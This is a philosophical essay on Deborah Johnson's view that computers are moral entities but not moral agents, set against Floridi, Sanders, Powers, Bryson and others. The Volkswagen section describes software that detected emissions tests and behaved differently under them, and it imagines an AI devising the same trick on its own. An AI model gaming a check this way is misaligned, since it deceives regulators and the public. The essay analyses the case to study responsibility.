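# Deborah G. Johnson on Computers as Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents

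## Who is Deborah Johnson, and what dispute was she answering?

Deborah G. Johnson is an American philosopher who wrote *Computer Ethics* (1985), the first major textbook on the moral problems that computers raise. In 2006 she argued that computers are part of morality but that no computer is a moral agent on its own. She was answering writers who thought that some software already qualified as a moral agent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, both at Oxford, had published a detailed case for that view in 2004.

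### The textbook and the "uniqueness debate"

Johnson came to the subject through a colleague. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that the problems in his course often changed when computers were involved, and he came to think some were wholly new. Johnson, who worked in the same department, disagreed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* recounts. She granted that computers gave old problems "a new twist" but denied that they created unprecedented ones. The two argued over cases, and in the 1990s other scholars joined what became the uniqueness debate.

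By the early 1980s Johnson had moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where she won a grant to write teaching modules on computer ethics and then turned them into the textbook. She wrote on its first page that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". The book covered the ownership of software, privacy, the duties of computer professionals and the distribution of power, and it became the main text for courses across the English-speaking world. New editions followed in 1994, 2001 and 2009, the last with the computer scientist Keith Miller, who was also her co-author in the dispute over machine agency.

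She later held an endowed chair of applied ethics at the University of Virginia. WGBH's *Deborah G. Johnson*, a short profile from the Boston broadcaster, places the chair in the engineering school's department of science, technology and society. Scholars in that field study how social institutions and technology shape each other. Their work influenced Johnson, who in *Computer systems* (2006) took her definition of technology from sociologists and historians who refuse to study a machine apart from the people around it.

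### New species, old genus

Johnson fully stated her early view in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999), an excerpt from the textbook's third edition. She started from the philosopher James Moor's idea that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do new things that no rule covers. When programmers wrote the first software, for instance, nobody had settled whether anyone could own it.

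One way to fill such a vacuum is to apply the nearest existing rule. Johnson called this the traditionalist account and thought it too mechanical. Lawyers could not simply apply property law to a program, because they first had to decide what a program was. It might be the expression of an idea, which copyright protects. It might be a process for changing the inside of a machine, or a series of "mental steps" that a person could in principle think through, which would make it unfit for ownership. The question had no correct answer in advance, and Johnson argued that policy makers partly made software what it is by choosing how to treat it.

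Johnson's own proposal, which borrowed from biology, was that computer ethics deals with "new species of generic moral problems." The genus is a familiar kind of problem, such as privacy, harm, property or responsibility, and the new species has features that no earlier member of the genus had. For example, a thief who takes a bicycle leaves its owner without one, but a person who copies a program leaves the original where it was. Rules about property therefore need extending and sometimes rethinking, but they don't need a new ethical theory behind them.

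She defended this with a thought experiment. Suppose creatures from outer space arrive who walk and talk like human beings but sometimes behave strangely. People could call the strange behavior immoral only if it resembled something they already had a moral name for, such as lying or killing. Similarly, people could recognize a computing problem as a moral problem only if it connected with existing moral ideas. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that those ideas stay unchanged, and Johnson allowed that a new species of moral problem can strain the old categories or fall under several of them.

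That concession brought Johnson closer to Maner than the name of the debate suggests. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1999), Maner held that computing had turned the question "What do I own?" into the question of what it means to own something. Johnson could have accepted this example, but she and Maner disagreed about what it called for. Maner thought that when a problem has no good analogy, people have to find new moral values and principles.

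Floridi and Sanders entered this debate before they wrote about machine agents. *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders 2002) classed Johnson under "the conservative approach" and objected that her metaphor of a new species settles nothing. A new species may differ from its ancestors trivially or drastically, and they said she gave no way to tell which. They also objected that she named no particular ethical theory to apply, so people who followed her approach would fall back on common sense and analogy. Their objection to the metaphor is fair. Their claim that conservatives rule out a new theory without explicit argument is less fair, since the creatures from space are an argument, though not a conclusive one.

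Floridi and Sanders's alternative, "information ethics", holds that every informational object, living or not, can be wronged, and it counts damage to such objects as an evil. Their article quoted Johnson's statement that "ethical issues are always about human beings". The two sides already disagreed about whether ethics centers on human beings two years before Floridi and Sanders argued for artificial moral agents.

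Both parts of Johnson's later position developed from the 1999 essay. She argued that computers change the "instrumentation" of human action, meaning the physical events through which a person does something. Someone alone in a room can press a few keys and release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. A customer who pays in a computerized shop also leaves a lasting record, which the shop can combine with other records into a profile. A technology that changes actions in this way is not morally neutral, but in each of her examples a person performs the action.

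When Johnson turned to machine agency, she asked "whether a new kind of moral being has been created". As in her earlier answer to Maner, she held that the novelty is real but falls within a familiar kind. The earlier answer did not prove the later one, because one could agree that computing raises only familiar problems of harm and privacy and still suppose that a machine might be doing the harm. Johnson was also willing to imagine people calling the behavior of the creatures from space immoral, even though those creatures are not human. She therefore needed a separate argument for excluding machines from moral agency, which she based on what it takes to intend an action.

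### Agents, patients, artifacts and systems

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being that others can harm or help in a way that matters morally. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent.

An artifact is a thing that people have made, considered apart from its social setting. A sociotechnical system consists of artifacts together with the people, practices and institutions that make and use them. A car, as an artifact, is steel, glass and rubber that moves when someone presses a pedal. The sociotechnical system also includes the driver, the driving test, the speed limit, the garage, the insurer and the engineers who designed the brakes. If the car hits a pedestrian, inspecting the artifact may reveal a worn brake, but finding out that the garage skipped the service or that the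 manufacturer knew of the fault requires investigating the system.

Johnson argued that the car as a bare object is an abstraction, because to see it that way one must first mentally subtract everything that gives it a use and a meaning. Most people would say instead that the car is real and the system is a loose way of speaking. The same argument applies to computers, but the word "computer" sometimes refers to the object and sometimes to the whole system it belongs to, so people who argue over whether computers are moral agents can easily shift from one meaning to the other.

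### Floridi and Sanders: morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also made abstraction central, but reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that people disagree about what an agent is because they describe the same thing at different levels of abstraction without saying so. A level of abstraction is the set of features one chooses to observe when describing a system. A car's owner may attend to locks and storage, a mechanic to the engine and bodywork, and an insurer to market value and the price of parts, and each describes the car correctly. On this account, something is an agent only at a stated level, although some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

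They then proposed three criteria. At the chosen level, an agent must show:

- interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other;
- autonomy: the system can change its state without an outside stimulus;
- adaptability: the system's experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the level. Menace, which the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961, is a set of matchboxes and colored beads that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each of the roughly 300 boxes represents a position the device can face, and the beads inside represent the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. Over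 many games, this eliminates the losing moves.

Someone who watches a single game sees a player that responds to its opponent and chooses moves without a visible rule, so Menace looks interactive and autonomous but not adaptive. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so at that level it is also adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who opens the same matchboxes finds only a fixed procedure for counting beads, so at that level Menace is neither adaptive nor an agent. Floridi and Sanders thought the tournament view appropriate for most modern software, because its users cannot read the code.

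To be a moral agent, an agent need only be capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. We can apply the whole test to another of their cases, a junk-mail filter that learns from its user. Suppose an observer sees the messages arriving, the folder each one lands in and the user's corrections, but not the program.

The filter is interactive because it takes in mail and sorts it. Its sorting also changes in ways the observer can't explain from what is visible, so it counts as autonomous. It is adaptive because when the user moves a message out of the junk folder, it lets similar messages through the next time. These three properties make it an agent at this level, and because it can harm someone by sending a job offer to the junk folder, it is also a moral agent.

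People use ethical judgment to set a threshold for errors, say one misfiled message in a hundred, and the machine does the arithmetic. The filter is morally good as long as it stays within that threshold and evil if it does not.

Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or an evil if it is the source of it, whereas responsibility requires the right intentions and opens the agent to praise and blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber is the source of a good deed, even though it is only playing a game. Accountable machines can face a kind of censure without blame when their keepers repair, disconnect or delete them. In their abstract, Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality".

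They answered the objection that a machine has no intentions by saying that no one can observe intentions directly, in machines or in people, and that a test should use only what an observer can check. They imagined watching two carers through a camera. Both respond to a patient, make their own decisions and revise their methods, but one kills the patient and the other cures her. One carer is human and the other is a program. If the observer cannot tell which is which, they argued, there are no grounds for calling only one of them a moral agent. This reasoning holds if the observer has only the camera's view. It gives no reason to rely on that view alone when deciding who did wrong, and an investigator at a real hospital would soon look for other evidence.

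They also had a practical motive. Large teams build software from parts made by others, managers shape it as much as programmers do, and some of it keeps changing after release. People looking for a guilty individual may therefore find no one or blame the wrong person. In a sentence quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), they wrote that if machines are accountable, "we are less likely to assign responsibility at any cost". Critics feared instead that attention to the machine would lead people to overlook its makers and owners. Johnson raised this worry as an objection to the choice of level itself, first alone in 2006 and then with her textbook co-author in Johnson and Miller (2008), *Un-making artificial moral agents*.

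### The choice Johnson thought false

The dispute is partly about words. If a moral agent must bear responsibility, then the junk-mail filter is not one, and Floridi and Sanders would agree that it bears none. Johnson noticed that "artificial moral agent" can have a strong sense, in which the machine is like a human agent, or a weak sense, in which it performs a task for someone and the result matters morally. When describing the debate in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers wrote that people would hesitate to switch off a moral agent in the strong sense and would hold it responsible for its good and evil deeds.

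But she did not think that better definitions would end the dispute, because the debate allowed only two positions. Either computers are moral agents, or morality concerns only the people who use them and the machines themselves are neutral. Johnson agreed with the defenders of machine agency that computers matter morally, and with their opponents that computers are not agents. These claims are compatible. Suppose an engineer builds a filter that discards every message written in Arabic. The filter is not to blame, but there is something morally wrong with how it works, and that remains true after the engineer leaves the company. Johnson used the term "moral entity" for things like this, which belong to morality because of how people have made them behave.

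## Why does she say a computer is a moral entity but cannot be a moral agent?

To decide whether a computer can be a moral agent, Johnson first asked what an action is. All behavior has causes, but only some behavior also has reasons. A woman's beliefs and desires can explain why she left a party early, but they can't explain why she sneezed, and she doesn't deserve blame for sneezing. Johnson held that people can be morally responsible only for behavior that has reasons, and that almost every moral theory assumes this. Even utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, urge people to choose some acts over others, which would be pointless if people could not choose.

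From the philosophy of action she took five conditions that behavior must meet to count as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. An outward event occurs, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
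5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

In the account of action that Johnson uses, an intending to act is the mental state that, together with belief and desire, makes someone act. Defenders of machine agency can either reject this account, as Floridi and Sanders did, or accept it and show that computers meet its conditions. Johnson said she would use the account rather than defend it, so her argument has little force against people who reject it.

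### The life-support machine

One of her examples is a computer signal that turns off a life-support machine. Suppose a hospital computer sends the signal after misreading a sensor. The signal is an outward event caused by changes inside the computer. It stops the ventilator, which harms a moral patient. The computer therefore meets every condition except the one about mental states. Johnson argued that a computer's states can count as internal even though they are all physical, because brain states are physical too, and people still distinguish them from movements of the arms and legs.

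A nurse who switched off the same machine could meet all five conditions. She might believe that the patient was suffering, want the suffering to stop, and intend to stop it. Johnson thought people were speaking metaphorically when they said that a computer "thinks" a patient has died. She argued that stretching the word "mental" to cover computers would only blur the idea of moral agency.

Johnson put more weight on the intending to act, which she thought computers would lack even if they had other mental states. In her example, John believes that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants to stop her, and sees a gun. He picks it up and shoots her. Jack has the same beliefs and desires but does not shoot. Only John formed an intending to act, a difference Johnson attributed to the two men's freedom. She admitted that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but thought that morality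 makes no sense without it.

The example proves less than she wanted. Two men with the same beliefs and desires can still differ in other ways. Jack may be more squeamish or more used to obeying the law, and this could explain his restraint without any gap in the chain of causes. Two computers with the same data and goals could differ in a similar way.

If John and Jack are instead alike in every respect until the moment of choice, the example runs into the problem of luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes. Nothing about the two men beforehand would explain the difference between them, so the difference looks like luck, and it is hard to see why John should be blamed for it.

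Christopher Franklin replies that an agent's reasons can explain a choice by making it more likely, even if they don't make it inevitable. Alfred Mele argues that responsibility builds up over a lifetime, as earlier choices change the odds of later ones. People make the first of these choices as small children, when they bear only a little responsibility. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if he might have snatched it. These replies may show that John can still be responsible, but neither philosopher identifies a kind of indeterminism that only human beings could have.

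### From "no way of knowing" to "never"

Some defenders of machine agency had argued that if free behavior is behavior that prior causes do not determine, some computers may be free. They pointed to neural networks, which learn to do things that their programmers neither specified nor understand. The example is weak, because a system can be unpredictable and still deterministic, but Johnson did not press this point. She allowed that some computers may be non-deterministic, and so "free" in some sense. But she replied that people and computers have different kinds of bodies, so we have "no way of knowing" whether their non-determinism is alike in the way that matters morally.

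Yet she concluded that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. This does not follow, because if nobody can know that a computer's freedom is like a person's, nobody can know that it is different. Her premise supports suspending judgment, or perhaps treating computers as non-agents until there is better evidence. Nobody can observe another person's freedom either, though Johnson could answer that other people have brains like one's own. That is a good reason to be more confident about people than about computers, but it does not show that computers can never be moral agents.

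Johnson could better defend her view by appealing to the word "independent." She wrote that future computers, however independently they behave, will still be products of human behavior, institutions and decisions. If a product cannot be an independent agent, then no computer can be one, and the puzzle about non-determinism no longer matters. But Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, point out that a test which excludes machines because of their origins would also exclude people. Parents produce children, and schools and laws shape them. Designers may control a machine's goals more closely than parents control a child's, but this is a difference of degree, and it shrinks as machines learn more for themselves.

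### Does agency need that kind of freedom?

Behdadi and Munthe also observe that Johnson seems to hold a libertarian view of free will. Libertarians about free will think that people have it and that they could not have it if prior causes determined their choices. Compatibilists think that a choice can be free even if prior causes determined it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies a version of compatibilism to machines and reports that almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists.

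To pass List's test, a system must act on goals and representations of the world, have alternatives to choose from, and have intentions of its own that make the difference to what it does. A competent adult who signs a contract meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker who breaks a vase.

List argues that whether a computer running a deterministic program has alternatives depends on the level of description. A complete description of the machine's logic gates leaves only one possible next step. A description of its goals and information is coarser. Many different arrangements of the gates fit it, and these can lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at that level. The same is true of a person and her neurons. List thinks the coarser level is the right one for questions about free will, provided it best explains what the system does.

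If List is right, neither John nor a computer needs any mysterious freedom to be responsible. But the computer would still need real beliefs and intentions, and Johnson would say that List only describes it as if it had them. List answers that a successful explanation is evidence that the things it refers to exist, as the success of physics is evidence for gravity. The disagreement is then again about mental states, which Johnson discussed much less than freedom.

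In particular, she did not say what makes a state mental. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, counts her among the skeptics who seem to presuppose consciousness. Semler argues that a person can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and can intend to raise an arm without any particular experience of intending. These examples are persuasive, but the people in them are all conscious. For a being that is never conscious, Semler relies more on the leading theories of belief, most of which define a belief by what it represents or what it does. Even if such a being had beliefs, it would also need moral concepts and moral understanding to be a moral agent.

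### Powers's case for machines with reasons

The philosopher Thomas Powers, who had worked out the account of action with Johnson, kept it in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013) but reached a different conclusion. Powers assumed that whatever made human beings moral agents is entirely physical. It follows that moral agency does not require a soul, and that a computer could in principle have every ability it does require.

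Powers distinguished internal from external intentional states. A map is about a city only because people made it and read it that way, so its intentional state is external. A man's fear of spiders is internal because it is his own. To be a moral agent, a computer would have to act on internal states, which would be its own reasons. Powers thought that future computers could have such states without being conscious, and he doubted that people would owe them any moral concern.

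One objection is that nobody will find a reason by looking inside a computer's hardware or software. Powers replied that nobody will find one by looking inside a brain either. A brain scan of a man behaving strangely shows blood oxygen, but the man explains his behavior by his beliefs and plans. Another objection is that programmers put everything into the computer. Powers compared the computer to a child, whose genes and early lessons also come from outside but who still grows up to act for its own reasons.

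The comparison shows that an outside origin doesn't have to prevent a being from having its own reasons, but not how to tell when a machine has them. In one of Powers's examples, a computer kills a man named Jones because it represents where Jones is, that Jones is to be killed, and that it should use lethal force. If an electrical surge had caused the killing, the computer would not be an agent. But a guided missile also stores a target and an instruction to strike, and it kills when it works normally, so Powers needs some way to distinguish the computer from the missile.

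He also said he could think of no possible evidence that a computer's states mean nothing to it. He was applying Johnson's "no way of knowing" in the machine's favor. This leaves open the possibility that the states do mean something to the computer, which is enough for Powers but not for Johnson.

### What designers put into things

Johnson's claim that computers are moral entities does not depend on how this dispute ends. Moral philosophers had traditionally grouped machines with rocks and rivers, because all of them behave from necessity, and had treated the whole group as morally neutral. Johnson thought this hid an important difference. If someone swings a stick at a rock, the stick behaves predictably, but nobody designed it to do so. A search engine turns typed words into a list of results because people designed it to, even though they did not specify the list for every query.

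She called this feature the artifact's "intentionality", meaning the way its designers set it up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. It has no effect until a user supplies an input. She conceded that the line between natural and human-made things can blur, since a hunter who throws a stick as a spear has turned a natural object into a tool. But she argued that without the line, people could not ask what humans have done to the world or what they ought to do next.

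Her simplest example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and a child steps on many years later. Nobody is operating the mine when it kills the child, and neither its designer nor the soldiers intended to kill this child. Johnson still distinguished the death from one in a rockfall, because people's decisions explain why the child died there. The designer made a device that explodes under enough pressure from any source, and the soldiers chose to bury it in that field.

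The example also shows why she wanted to evaluate the artifact as well as the people. A mine that disarmed itself after a month would be morally better than this one, even if the same soldiers buried it in the same field for the same purpose.

Johnson then considered a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of harmful code, in each one it finds. The program tracks which techniques work on which machines and becomes more efficient. Eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson held that this changes nothing important. The program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn, and if the designer and user don't know what it will do, they are taking a risk.

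This is convincing for the worm, because the people who made and launched it meant to break into computers. It is less convincing for a program with a harmless purpose that learns to do something harmful, because what it learns depends partly on what it encounters. Its designer's purposes therefore explain less of its behavior than they do for the mine. The designer and user still took part, but Johnson's argument does not determine how much blame they deserve, and others have argued that such cases leave a responsibility gap.

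Johnson wrote that in both examples the designer, artifact and user act together, and that all three can be morally evaluated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek also finds three forms of agency in human action. However, he locates moral agency in the combination of people and things, while Johnson treats the artifact as a component of human agency. She thought it dangerous to call computers independent agents because this encourages people to believe that technology develops by its own logic, which discourages them from trying to change its course.

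Her use of the word "intentionality" is a problem, however, because in the philosophy of mind it means being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. A landmine is only ready to explode and has no representation of the child or of anything else.

There is still some reason to use the word "intentionality" for artifacts. Powers, following the philosopher John Haugeland, noted that where there is intentionality, things can go wrong. A shovel that does not fit the hand is a bad shovel, and a mine that fails to explode is defective, but a stick that snaps has not failed at anything. Artifacts can therefore be judged by a standard that does not apply to natural objects. But people set that standard, and "function" would describe it just as well. Johnson also said that their intentionality brings computers closer to moral agency than natural objects are. This sounds more plausible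 than it should because she used "intentionality" both for what minds do and for what artifacts are built to do.

### The Volkswagen software

In a later paper, which appeared online in 2018, Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio separated the two meanings into causal agency and intentional agency. Causal agency is the power to bring something about, which an alarm clock has when it wakes someone. Intentional agency is the capacity to act on intentions, which they said artifacts have only metaphorically. When people act with artifacts, the two kinds combine into what Johnson and Verdicchio called triadic agency.

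Their example was the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software switched on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and switched it off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

The designers in this triad were the engineers who wrote the software. The users were the company's top managers, because Johnson and Verdicchio counted anyone who commissions an artifact for a purpose as a user. The managers wanted a car that would perform well and pass the test, and the software made it appear that they had one. The engineers, the managers and the software all contributed to the fraud, but only the people could be responsible for it.

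The managers blamed the engineers. Applying triadic agency means looking at what each group intended, though this does not settle who was right. The managers had set the goals and created a company where engineers were afraid to admit they could not meet them.

Johnson and Verdicchio also gave a new reason for holding only people responsible. In 2006 Johnson had based responsibility on freedom, but she and Verdicchio later described it as a way of getting people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can prevent harm. This argument does not need any mysterious freedom. However, it would also seem to justify holding a machine responsible if the machine behaved better when people blamed it.

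They then imagined that an AI had replaced the engineers and invented the same trick by itself. They argued that one should then look at an earlier triad, in which managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it, and ask whether anyone had required the AI to obey the law. Even if a superintelligent machine set its own goals and carried them out, they would trace its history back to human decisions.

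Johnson and Verdicchio still thought that computation and intention are different kinds of thing. But they admitted that they had no decisive evidence that a computer could not have intentions, and they did not say "never," as Johnson had in 2006. Their remaining claim is that people must answer for building and using a machine, which could be true even if the machine were also a moral agent.

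## Is a machine's moral status discovered or decided?

In 2006 Johnson treated the moral status of computers as something that careful argument could discover. That year she and Keith Miller also discussed machine agency in a short conference paper, *A dialogue on responsibility, moral agency, and IT systems*. Two years later, in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, they treated moral status as something people would have to decide, and argued that it is misleading to ask whether machines really are moral agents. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, quotes the question they preferred: "How should we conceptualize computer systems that behave independently?"

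### Machines whose meaning is unsettled

Johnson and Miller relied on an idea from the sociology of technology called interpretive flexibility. While a technology is new, different groups understand and design it differently, and they settle on what it is only later. Victorian bicycles, for example, had one very high wheel, and manufacturers changed the design partly because people thought it was dangerous and improper for women to ride.

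Luthra adds the example of the electronic synthesizer. In the 1960s Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built synthesizers with similar electronics. Moog's had a keyboard, while Buchla's had touch-sensitive pads because he did not want to be limited to a keyboard's notes. Moog's version prevailed, although nothing in the circuits required a keyboard.

Johnson and Miller thought "artificial agent" was still at this early stage. Engineers, philosophers and users had not yet agreed on what such machines were, so they could still choose how to describe them. Johnson and Miller wanted descriptions that kept computers "tethered to humans", meaning the people who create and deploy them.

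This was also their objection to Floridi and Sanders, who had classed a junk-mail filter as an agent at a level of abstraction that leaves out its code. Johnson and Miller thought such a level dangerous for questions of responsibility because it hides the system's makers. Suppose a manager cancels the filter's testing, and the filter later discards a letter from a hospital, causing the patient to miss an operation. Someone who observes only messages, folders and corrections will see the filter's mistake but not the manager's decision.

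Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* describes another of Johnson and Miller's arguments. A scientific model has to match the world, so a model of the tides fails if the water rises at a different hour than it predicts. An operational model only has to produce a useful result, so a program that trades shares can make money without reasoning as a human trader does. Similarly, a traffic light and a police officer can direct the same traffic, but Johnson and Miller denied that this makes them morally alike because, they argued, morality is more than performing a function.

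This is a good reply to anyone who infers moral agency from performance alone, but it does not show that a program lacks whatever the officer has. Someone would have to examine how the program works to find that out, and the answer would not depend on how people chose to describe it.

### What people can decide

People can decide whether to call a computer an agent, but they cannot decide whether it has beliefs or forms an intending to act, just as the Victorians could decide what a bicycle was for but not whether falling off one would hurt. Johnson's 2006 claim was about what computers have, and her 2008 claim was about what to call them, so she could consistently hold both. But then the question of what computers have is still a real one, and deciding what to call them does not answer it.

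If a machine's moral status is instead entirely up to people, Johnson's claim that computers "can never be" independent moral agents is false, because a society could decide that they are. Johnson could still say that no society ever should decide this, but that would be advice rather than a claim about what is possible.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts this consequence. In *Patiency is not a virtue* (2018), she argues that nobody can discover whether an AI system should have moral status, because societies keep rebuilding both their machines and their ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her definition of a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". She thinks people may well be able to build machines with the relevant capacities, but sees no good reason to do so.

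Bryson's position is more consistent than Johnson's because it does not depend on claiming that such machines are impossible. However, it has an awkward result. If a society refused to treat some of its adults as responsible, they would not be moral agents by Bryson's definition, and the society would have made no factual mistake about them.

Johnson had earlier called artifacts moral agents herself, in a 2004 workshop paper with Thomas Powers that Brey (2014) discusses in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*. Speed bumps and potholes both slow cars down, but Johnson and Powers counted only the speed bump as an agent because its designers intended that effect. They said they had "practical reasons for calling technological artifacts agents", chiefly that it drew attention to the moral effects of design. By 2008 Johnson feared that the same word would draw attention away from designers.

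Brey agreed that people should judge such a concept by its usefulness. A good concept highlights something important without hiding something else important. He thought calling artifacts agents failed this test because it hid the difference between a speed bump, which people can only build, alter or remove, and a person, whom they can also try to persuade.

Johnson and Miller's worry about responsibility is relevant to this choice of words, but it is not evidence about what machines are. If telling a man that his illness is inherited made him stop taking his medicine, his doctor would have a reason to choose her words carefully, but no reason to doubt that the illness was inherited.

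It is also uncertain whether the word "agent" has the effect they feared. Luthra thinks treating machines as if they were moral agents helps people see how much responsibility the designers have. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, for example, defend ethical machines. In their contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they wrote that they wanted to build machines that make ethical decisions, and that a machine's human designers and builders should be blamed for its unethical behavior.

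But the Andersons are specialists, and other people may be easier to mislead. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, examined the publicity about an experiment in which a simulated robot tried to stop simulated people from falling into a hole. They concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the robot was making ethical decisions. This is a reason to describe robots carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone escaped blame. To test whether calling a machine an agent reduces the blame people place on its manufacturer, an experimenter could describe the same accident to two groups, call the machine an agent in only one description, and compare how much each group blamed the manufacturer.

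### A program that can rewrite itself

A program that changes its own instructions is a harder case for keeping computers tied to their makers. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) asked whether such a program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They borrowed Floridi and Sanders's method but compared two levels of abstraction, the user's and the designer's.

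Grodzinsky and her colleagues imagined a table that controls what a program does. In the simplest case, the program cannot modify the table. A user may not be able to tell such a program from a person, but the designer can. They concluded that this program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

At the other extreme, the program can modify the whole table. They argued that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even if the program can learn and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. This is plausible, because the designer chose to build something that could change in this way. Similarly, a person who lights a fire on a dry hillside is still to blame if the wind spreads it.

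However, this second conclusion is only about the designer. It would still be true if the program were also a moral agent, because blaming one party does not require excusing another. If a junior doctor gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital can blame both her and the consultant who left her unsupervised. So people could call a machine a moral agent without excusing its makers, although makers who want to avoid blame would have an obvious reason to blame the machine instead.

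### The case for building moral machines

Some philosophers and engineers want to build artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argued that nobody had given a good reason to do this. They pointed out that lawn mowers can injure people, and that manufacturers respond by fitting guards over the blades rather than building moral reasoning into the mowers. They also argued that machines can work in morally serious settings without taking over moral roles. Corti, for example, is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the human operator.

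In 2020 Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, replied that there are strong reasons to develop such agents responsibly. They used a scale from the philosopher James Moor, which has four levels:

- an ethical impact agent has morally significant effects, like a kettle that can burn someone's hand;
- an implicit ethical agent behaves ethically because of its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount;
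- an explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and acts on them;
- a full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Formosa and Ryan mostly defended building explicit ethical agents. They described a driverless car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller group because it is programmed to maximize happiness. They called its ethics simplistic and left open whether anyone should build it, but thought engineers probably could.

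Formosa and Ryan also answered the objection that people disagree too much about ethics to program it. People agree that killing for fun is wrong, and they broadly agree on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. Another objection was that nobody can write ethics down as a set of instructions. Formosa and Ryan replied that the same seemed true of expert play at the board game Go, which machines mastered anyway.

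Johnson could accept all of this and keep her position. She could call the car a moral entity because it has no free will and people chose the rule that it should count pedestrians. The remaining disagreement is a practical one over whether machines should weigh moral considerations at all.

Formosa and Ryan have the better case here, at least for some machines. A guard works on a lawn mower because the danger is always the same. But suppose a care robot finds that an elderly man has stopped eating, and he asks it not to tell his daughter. No guard can settle whether his privacy matters more than his health. The robot's makers could have it refer every such case to a nurse, but if no nurse is available, it will need some way to weigh the two, which it could do without being responsible for the result.

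In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than from rules or consequences.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue instead that AI systems in government should have no moral status of their own. They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears. For example, if a welfare office wrongly stops a woman's payments, the clerk might blame the software while the supplier blames the office's rules.

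Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from design choices about the technology and the institution. They would keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure staff can check whether a system is working correctly. They also connect accountability with penalties, because an official can lose a promotion or go to prison and cares about both. This makes Johnson and Miller's advice more practical, because an auditor can check whether a named official answers for each decision.

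Floridi had moved in the other direction. In 2004 he and Sanders argued that machines could be accountable but not responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2016 he was arguing that machines could share responsibility for harm that no individual intended. Suppose hundreds of trading programs each sell a few shares. Each sale is harmless by itself, but together they wipe out people's savings. Floridi would start from the harm to the savers, identify every agent that helped cause it, human or artificial, and try to change how those agents behave.

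This avoids a fruitless search for one guilty person. But an engineer normally has to change a program to change its behavior, and someone has to make sure that the engineer does it. If responsibility is a way of getting agents to behave better, most of the improvement comes from holding the engineer responsible.

### Agents that act for someone else

Johnson accepted some talk of machine agency. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, published the same year as her paper with Miller, she and Powers compared computers with lawyers and stockbrokers. Most theories of moral agency start from someone who pursues her own interests within moral limits. A lawyer instead pursues her client's interests, within the limits of her role. Johnson and Powers called this surrogate agency and thought it was a good model for computer programs, which also act for someone else, using information and constraints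 that person provides.

A client can sue a stockbroker who does not show enough care. Johnson and Powers suggested that people should develop similar standards of care for programs, perhaps before putting them into use. They also noted that a stockbroker is often responsible for keeping her information up to date, while the quality of a program's information depends on the program and the person it serves.

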